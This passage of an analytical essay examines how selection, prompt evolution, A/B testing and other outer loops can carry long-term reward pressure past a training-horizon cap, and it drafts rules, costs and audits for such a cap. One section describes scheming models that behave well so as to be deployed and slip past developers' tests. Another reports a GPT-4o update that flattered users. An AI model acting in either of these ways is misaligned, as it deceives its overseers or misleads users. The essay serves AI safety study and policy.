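Carlsmith gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the final game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to win the last one would have an advantage. But he thinks this kind of selection may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details. Another example is "grad student descent", in which researchers try many algorithms and keep the ones that work. He considers this generally weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming.

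A calculation supports him when the choice happens once. Choosing one of N models conveys at most log₂N bits of information. If the models' scores follow a normal distribution, we can also calculate how far above average the best one will be:

| Models to choose from | Information, at most | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.5 |
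| 100 | 6.6 bits | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 4.9 |

By comparison, 1,000 rounds of reinforcement learning with 500 pass-or-fail attempts each could supply up to 500,000 bits, which the algorithm uses to make the particular actions in those attempts more or less likely.

A lead of 3.2 standard deviations can also be small in practice. Suppose 1,000 agents trained on daily profit earn $10,000 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $300. The best would earn about $10,970, and some of that lead would be luck. If an agent's tendency to build panels correlates at only 0.2 with its monthly profit, the top earner's tendency would be about 0.65 standard deviations above average (0.2 × 3.24).

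However, 10 bits are enough to find a trait that one model in 1,000 has by chance, if that trait reliably makes the model rank first. The 1,000 agents would have a 63% chance of including at least one such model. Selection can therefore be good at finding a complicated strategy that already exists, even though it is poor at constructing one from nothing.

Selection becomes much stronger when the developer repeats it and the winners pass on their weights. A hundred rounds of choosing the best of 10 could convey up to 332 bits of information. Daily training discourages starting a panel because doing so loses a point on the first day, so selection has to overcome that pressure, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma when the intervals were short. If starting a panel lost no points that day, daily training would not discourage it, and even weak selection could spread the habit.

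### Repeated selection of language models

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a model at once with reinforcement learning, tested them regularly on separate tasks, and replaced the weights of weak copies with those of strong ones. Each copy's training settings, such as the learning rate, could also change during training. The method did better than eight independent runs with the same computing power on two sets of reasoning problems and two sets of tasks that require many rounds of tool use.

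The size of the gain depended on the initial settings. On a set of logic puzzles, with carefully tuned settings, independent runs averaged 75.4% and the full method 77.6%. With poor settings, independent runs fell to 40.9%, while the full method reached 76.4%. Selection alone, which left the poor settings unchanged, reached 70.1%. The outer loop made a substantial difference in that case, though much of the gain came from rescuing copies whose training had gone wrong.

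Another comparison separates the effect of choosing hyperparameters from the effect of copying weights. On a different benchmark, the researchers combined their population's final hyperparameters and trained eight new models with them. These models beat the original independent runs but not the full population-based method. Choosing hyperparameters by a long benchmark thus probably passes on less of the long-term pressure than copying the winners' weights does. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that an outer loop that copies weights can select directly for the behaviour that changes the environment.

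Xu and colleagues measured success on the same kind of task in both the inner and outer loops, so their results do not show whether selection can make a short-sighted language model far-sighted. Finding out would require little change to their method, because the test that ranks the copies is already separate from the reward that trains them. A developer could train the copies on daily profit and rank them by monthly profit.

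The developer could even drop the inner loop. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models by making 30 slightly altered versions of a model, scoring each one, and moving the original towards the alterations that scored well:

θ ← θ + (α/30) × Σₙ Zₙεₙ

θ is the model's weights, εₙ is the random noise added to version n, Zₙ is how far that version scored above or below the average, and α sets the size of the step. All 30 scores affect the update, so it carries more information than picking a winner would. The process repeats many times.

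The methods were tested on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result. The evolutionary method raised one 3-billion-parameter model's score from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning method, and it scored higher on all seven models tested. Researchers had widely assumed that such a search would not work with billions of weights.

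In the shop example, each of the 30 versions would trade for a month and get one score, its total profit. This is outcome training over the whole month, with no short-sighted part left. But a rule about rewarding actions arguably doesn't apply, because the algorithm never assigns credit to individual actions. As with chained episodes, real shops would produce results too slowly, so the developer would need a simulator.

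### Selecting prompts

An outer loop can also change a model's instructions instead of its weights. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes methods that evolve a population of prompts. A language model combines and rewrites the prompts, and those that lead to good task performance are kept. Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions for rewriting prompts.

A shop developer could start with 50 prompts, run each for a simulated month and rewrite the most profitable ones. After several rounds, the surviving prompt might include an instruction to keep a list of the happiest customers from the first day. The agent would then build panels even though no reward had trained it to, and an audit of its training would find nothing. A changed prompt is easier to inspect than changed weights because a person can read it. However, a prompt can also convey more information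 than a score. GEPA, another method in the survey, has the system review its results, so the rewritten prompt can include a specific lesson about why a month went badly.

### Choosing a model by what its users do later

Companies also select models after showing them to real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company chose updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It often tested many small changes separately, combined them, and evaluated the result. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing ratings and patterns of use.

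In April 2025 this process approved an update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the launch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing the *New York Times*, one candidate had become the favourite in testing because users came back more often, and daily and weekly return rates were key measures of success.

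A weekly return rate depends on what happens days after a conversation, so a one-day cap would forbid it as a reward. The cap would still allow a company to use it to choose between candidate models. One such choice conveys only a few bits of information, but a company that accepts or rejects 40 small changes this way could receive up to 40 bits. Selection was probably not the original source of the flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting model then passed an A/B test that could have screened it out.

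Selection can also spread traits that nobody measured. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) represented each model as a collection of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value to the world. In the simplest simulation, test scores had no relation to true value, and at the start about 25% of beliefs tested well but did harm. After repeated selection by test score, their share rose to about 35%. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner. The simulation contains no language models, so these percentages are weak evidence about real ones.

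Selection also happens across the industry. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole models and their descendants as an evolving population, where developers copy, distil or abandon models according to their benchmark performance. A developer that starts with a popular open model inherits the results of that selection, even if it never compares two models itself.

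### Models that aim to be chosen

All of these estimates assume that the models do not know about the selection and so cannot plan for it. If a shop agent wanted to stay in use and knew that the developer would keep the most profitable of 20 agents, it would have a reason to start a panel on day 2 of the trial month, even if daily training had discouraged panels.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a motive tends to spread if it leads to behaviour that makes developers keep the model that has it. Schemers need to be deployed, so they have a reason to do whatever the developer selects for. The post concludes that rewarding steps instead of outcomes does not change how strongly selection favours schemers, because they can behave well at each step just as they can aim for good results.

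Developers could try to discard models with bad motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own reward inside an isolated system. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept if it believes the offer. A model that wants to influence future deployments may refuse, because accepting could lead developers to stop using it. If developers repeatedly discard or retrain the models that accept, they may end up with models that are harder to catch.

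These are idealised types of model, and neither post reports an experiment in which selection produced them. The behavioural selection post also predicts that real models will fall well short of the behaviour that selection favours most, because training doesn't optimise them that thoroughly. The same outer loop could remove schemers if the developer's tests could identify them. A month's profit wouldn't identify them, because a schemer may earn as much as an honest shopkeeper.

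## What rules would close these routes, what would they cost, and who could check them?

A developer can follow the wording of the sample cap, or at least argue that it has, while the month's profit still shapes the shop agent through notes, critics, raters, teachers or selection. The simplest fix would be to write the definition of the effective horizon into the promise: "No result that arrives more than one day after an action may change how training treats that action, or others of its kind, by any path." This covers every route, but engineers would have little idea what to do differently, and auditors would have little idea which files to open. It therefore works better as a general principle with specific clauses under it.

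No developer seems to have published such clauses. The ones below are a draft for the shop.

| Route | Added clause | Legitimate work it would forbid | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | Rewards, critics and rating models may learn only from results that arrived within a day of the action, and their estimates may not include anything after that day. | Training a coding agent on whether its changes still work a month later | Same-day signals that predict distant results |
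| Memory | The developer must either wipe everything the agent can change between episodes or score each episode on its own results alone. | Teaching an agent to keep good notes by rewarding the success of a long research project | Note-writing skills that the agent already has |
| Approval | Overseers must rate actions from their own predictions, without seeing later results or consulting a forecaster who learned from them. | Letting customers rate advice after living with it for a month | What overseers learned before training began |
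| Copying | Teachers, and models that produced recorded attempts, must have met the cap themselves. Nobody may pick attempts by their distant results. | Learning from an open model whose training history is incomplete | Public text written by uncapped models |
| Selection | Results later than a day may decide only a small, declared number of choices between models, settings or prompts. Winners' weights may not go back into training. | Repeatedly testing which version of a product keeps its customers longest | Engineers' own lessons, and selection across the industry |

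### Why the wording is difficult

The critic clause limits the delay between an action and its recorded result. Limiting the age of the records instead would be a mistake, because it would still allow this morning's survey as evidence about a panel that the agent started a month ago. The clause also has to stop the critic's estimates at the end of the day, so that it can't bootstrap from one day to the next. In a simulator, the day has to be a simulated day. When a manager model delegates work, the clock has to start with the manager's first request.

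Even then, a developer could reward a same-day signal because it predicts distant results, much as researchers chose the "Love" reaction for Meta AI. Banning every measure chosen from long experience would leave a business with almost nothing to measure. A more practical rule would require the developer to record why it chose each reward, and would treat any change prompted by distant results as one of the choices that the selection clause limits.

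In a real shop, where the developer cannot erase contracts and customers, separate scoring is the only workable option. The memory clause must also require the developer to compare each day's attempt only with others that began from the same situation. It must also forbid dropping a day from training because of what happened later.

The approval clause causes the most trouble. Under a strict definition, an experienced manager's ratings carry distant results into training, but excluding her would leave the rating to people who know nothing about shops. The clause therefore has to allow experience gained before training and exclude results produced by the agents being trained. The manager can use her knowledge that cheap suppliers often deliver late, but she can't read the shop's monthly accounts while she is rating the agent. In a small company, she would soon hear how the month had gone anyway.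 An AI rater is easier to control because the developer can freeze it, but its own training has to satisfy the copying clause.

That clause applies to teachers, their teachers, and so on. Without a start date, no model could comply, because every language model has learned from text about how things turned out for people over years. The developer could exempt text from before a certain date and treat any later model with an unknown history as uncapped. How restrictive this is depends on the length of the cap. Many of today's agents were trained on tasks that software finishes in hours, so they might qualify as teachers under a one-day cap but not under a 50-step cap.

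The developer could limit selection with a budget measured in bits. A budget of 10 bits per release would allow one choice among about 1,000 models, or ten decisions to accept or reject a change. A company that tested 40 small changes on weekly return rates would use four times that budget. The budget also needs a safety exception, so that the developer can block a release if the agent harms customers during a month-long trial. But a developer that retrains after each failed trial until some version passes is selecting for passing the trial.

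### Laws that count a model's ancestors

Lawmakers have already had to decide when the rules for a model should depend on the teacher model it was distilled from. Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power, and distillation can produce a capable model with much less. If the law doesn't account for the teacher, a developer can stay below the threshold by distilling an existing model.

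New York's RAISE Act, on the safety of the most powerful models, at first covered some models because of the teacher model they were distilled from. The version that the legislature passed in 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

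This had three gaps as a model for the copying clause. The teacher had to qualify by its own size and cost, so a model distilled from a student wasn't covered. The definition of distillation required a larger model to train a smaller one, which left out copying between models of the same size. It also mentioned only supervised learning, so a developer could have argued that it excluded on-policy distillation, which usually runs on reinforcement learning software.

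The distillation rule never took effect. Governor Hochul had complained that the bill lacked specificity, and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that they removed both the cost threshold and the rule on distillation. Under the amended text, from the New York State Senate, a model's computing total still includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The total therefore includes the computing power used to train the weights a model started from, but not the power used to train a teacher model whose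 answers it copied.

The European Union made a similar change. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites the European Commission's draft guidelines as supporting the inclusion of teacher models, but the final *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, left them out. Under an annex, a company need not count towards a model's training compute the compute used to train parent models for distillation, train value functions and reward models, or run evaluations. These exclusions match the routes through teachers, critics and selection, so a horizon rule would have to reverse each of them. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reads another part of the guidelines as carrying the larger model's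 compute over to distilled versions, at least when deciding whether they are general-purpose models. The treatment of distillation may therefore be less settled than the annex suggests.

The annex is more useful on filtered data. If a company generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission wants it to count the computing power used for all 100. A developer who simulated 100 months of running a shop and kept the 10 most profitable would also have to count the computing power used for the other 90. The rule covers only the amount of computing, but a horizon rule could also require the company to explain why it discarded data.

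New York's law could also give a voluntary cap some legal force. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If the framework included the cap, the state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just large enough to be covered, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue. The developer could lawfully drop the cap by publishing a new framework and a justification within 30 days.

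### What the clauses would cost

MONA's most basic drawback is that it keeps agents from learning excellent strategies that nobody understands, as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues, who invented MONA, concede this. An agent limited to what its overseer can appreciate in advance might never play a move like AlphaGo's Move 37.

How much this matters depends on the mix of strategies that training would otherwise find. Suppose that nine out of ten baffling strategies in the shop gain $1,000 each, and the tenth does $20,000 of hidden damage. They lose $1,100 on average, so the shop is better off without them. If the damage is only $5,000, they gain $400 on average, and the cap costs the shop money. Nobody knows these figures for real systems, and the damage is harder to estimate than the gains because the worst cases may not have happened yet.

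Another objection is that the most valuable work can't be cut into short pieces. In an online debate about MONA, one commenter expected useful tasks to depend on long memory, so that developers would eventually reward agents over a year or even ten years. For example, a company might want an agent to choose which research projects to fund, and no single day's work would show whether the choice was right.

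This objection is strong only for some long tasks. The cap doesn't stop an agent from working for months, and an overseer's approval can replace the missing outcome reward wherever the overseer can judge the intermediate steps. A manager can see why a better supplier is worth $200, and developers can test a large software project every evening. The objection is stronger for work that people learn to do only by waiting for the results, such as picking research projects. But uncapped training is slow for such work too, since a year-long project gives one result a year. The loss would be greatest where a developer has a good simulator of slow events, because the cap would forbid long-horizon training that the simulator would make practical.

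Training on approval would also take a lot of human time. If a manager spends a minute rating each of the 2,400 actions in a month, that takes her 40 hours, and training might need thousands of such months. The developer would have to use a model trained to imitate her ratings instead, which would introduce errors.

The clauses would also put a developer at a greater disadvantage if it adopted them alone. Its rivals could go on training agents on 300-step tasks and copying its models, but it could not copy theirs. Anthropic's policy of trying to match a competitor's better safeguards offers little help, because it applies only when Anthropic could copy the safeguard at similar or lower cost. The more performance a cap sacrifices, the less likely it is to spread through that policy. A cap that applied to every leading developer would remove much of this disadvantage, but each would want to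 know whether the others were complying.

### Is a leaky cap still worth having?

The case for a partial cap is that training can reinforce a scheme only if the scheme earns reward within the period that training covers. Shortening this period, or weakening the signal from outcomes beyond it, leaves fewer schemes that training can reinforce. In the same debate, a defender of MONA made a version of this argument, and favoured the method even though he expected ordinary outcome training to cover fairly short periods.

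Suppose that the clauses close most of the routes, and that what is left carries a fraction f of the original long-term pressure. Training still favours a scheme if

f × delayed gain > cost today

The customer panel loses 1 point on day 1 but improves a later survey worth 74.7 points, so training favours it whenever f is above about 1.3%. Training favours a scheme with the same initial loss and a delayed gain of 5 points only when f is above 20%. If the clauses cut the pressure by 90%, training no longer favours the smaller scheme, but the panel still has a net gain of 6.5 points.

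A partial cap is thus weakest against the schemes with the largest rewards, which may include the most dangerous ones, such as seizing control of the reward. It still makes these schemes harder to learn, because a signal one-tenth as strong takes about 100 times as many attempts to detect if the other noise in the scores stays the same. The extra attempts could matter a great deal in a real shop but much less in a fast simulator.

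Even a perfect cap on outcomes would not limit goals that come from somewhere other than reward. A sceptic in the debate gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. A model could likewise acquire distant goals from the text it learned to predict.

### What an auditor with access could check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that the common calls for "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies are premature. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A horizon cap avoids part of this problem because it involves claims about records and software that are either true or false, such as "No survey result from day 28 affects the score on day 2." An audit could confirm that claim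 without showing that the model is safe.

The auditor would begin with the reward code, which should show whether the survey enters an earlier day's score directly. If the code calls a critic, reading the code is not enough, because anything the critic has learned about surveys is in its weights. The auditor could then copy the records, change the survey results, and rerun the whole scoring process, including the critic's training. In the earlier example, starting a panel on day 1 scored about +37 when the survey was worth 100. The score drops to −0.5 when the survey is set to 0. If the critic's predictions stop at the end of the day, the score is −0.5 in both cases.

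This test applies the definition of the effective horizon almost literally, and it would also expose shared rewards and filtered months. It works badly for human raters, who can't forget the real accounts, and for teacher models, which the developer would have to retrain from scratch.

Checking every update in a large run would be impractical, so an auditor would sample. If a fraction p of the updates break the rule, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is

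1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching a breach that affects 1% of updates, and a 26% chance if it affects 0.1%. These figures assume that the logs are complete and that a breach is recognisable in a single update. Neither assumption holds if the developer selected the best months and deleted the rest. The auditor might still notice that the developer's computers did enough work for 100 simulated months while its records contain only 10. The developer would then have to explain the difference from its data provenance records, which show where each training example came from and why the developer kept it.

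Ordinary behavioural tests provide much weaker evidence. An auditor could test whether an agent will give up a point today to write a note that helps next week. But a capped agent might also write the note, because its overseer approved of such notes or because it had learned to plan ahead from text about careful shopkeepers. Suppose that 80% of uncapped agents and 50% of capped agents would write it. An auditor who initially put the probability of a breach at 50% should raise it only to about 62% after seeing the note.

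A planted reward would be more informative. Suppose the agent chooses one of 16 ribbon colours for its parcels. The auditor picks a colour at random, say green, and secretly alters the training simulator so that customers who got a green ribbon on day 1 answer the day-28 survey a little more warmly. No overseer would predict this effect and no book about shopkeeping mentions it, so if the trained agent favours green, the survey has probably influenced its training. An agent that learned nothing from the surveys would match one randomly chosen colour 1 time in 16, and all three colours in three separate tests 1 time in 4,096. The test could detect the influence of critics, informed raters and repeated selection, even if the auditor didn't know which was responsible. It would miss a teacher trained elsewhere, and it might miss a single round of selection, which is too weak to pick up a small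 bonus. Nobody appears to have tried this test on a horizon cap.

Employees could reveal what the records leave out, such as a conversation in which a manager asked for a way around the cap. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends much stronger whistleblower protections to assure the public that AI companies follow their own policies. New York's final law includes neither such protections nor third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees are less likely to report accidental breaches, because they may not recognise them. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a warning from the evaluation field that "labs train on things they meant to avoid", which suggests that an honest developer could break its own cap without knowing.

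### What the public would learn

People outside the company would see very little of this. The transparency reports that New York will require must include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. None of these items concerns rewards or horizons. Outsiders could test the released model's behaviour and read whatever the company chose to publish about its methods. The European Commission can also demand information from providers, evaluate their models and, since August 2, 2026, fine them. But it uses these powers to enforce the AI Act, which contains no horizon cap.

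The best precedent for giving outsiders access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although it studied a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

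Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

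METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and could see details that readers of the public version could not have worked out. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A public statement about a cap could also mislead by omission, for example if it correctly said that no episode exceeded a day but left out the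 critic.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An audit of a cap would examine reward code and training methods, which fit this description closely, so the published version might contain little beyond a verdict. It would still be more useful than no report if the auditor had the right to say what it concluded, whether the company had removed anything, and whether the conclusion depended on the removed material. METR had those rights in November. Only weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked solely from the company's own internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, but under such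 terms the public might never hear of an audit that found a breach.

Auditing a cap would also take more work. METR could estimate the pace of progress from totals and trends, but a forbidden outcome might enter through one filter in one training run, so auditors would have to trace the data through every run at every developer that had promised to keep to the cap. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks and covered only one company, and the evaluator whom Haggstrom quotes already calls organisations like METR "woefully under-resourced".
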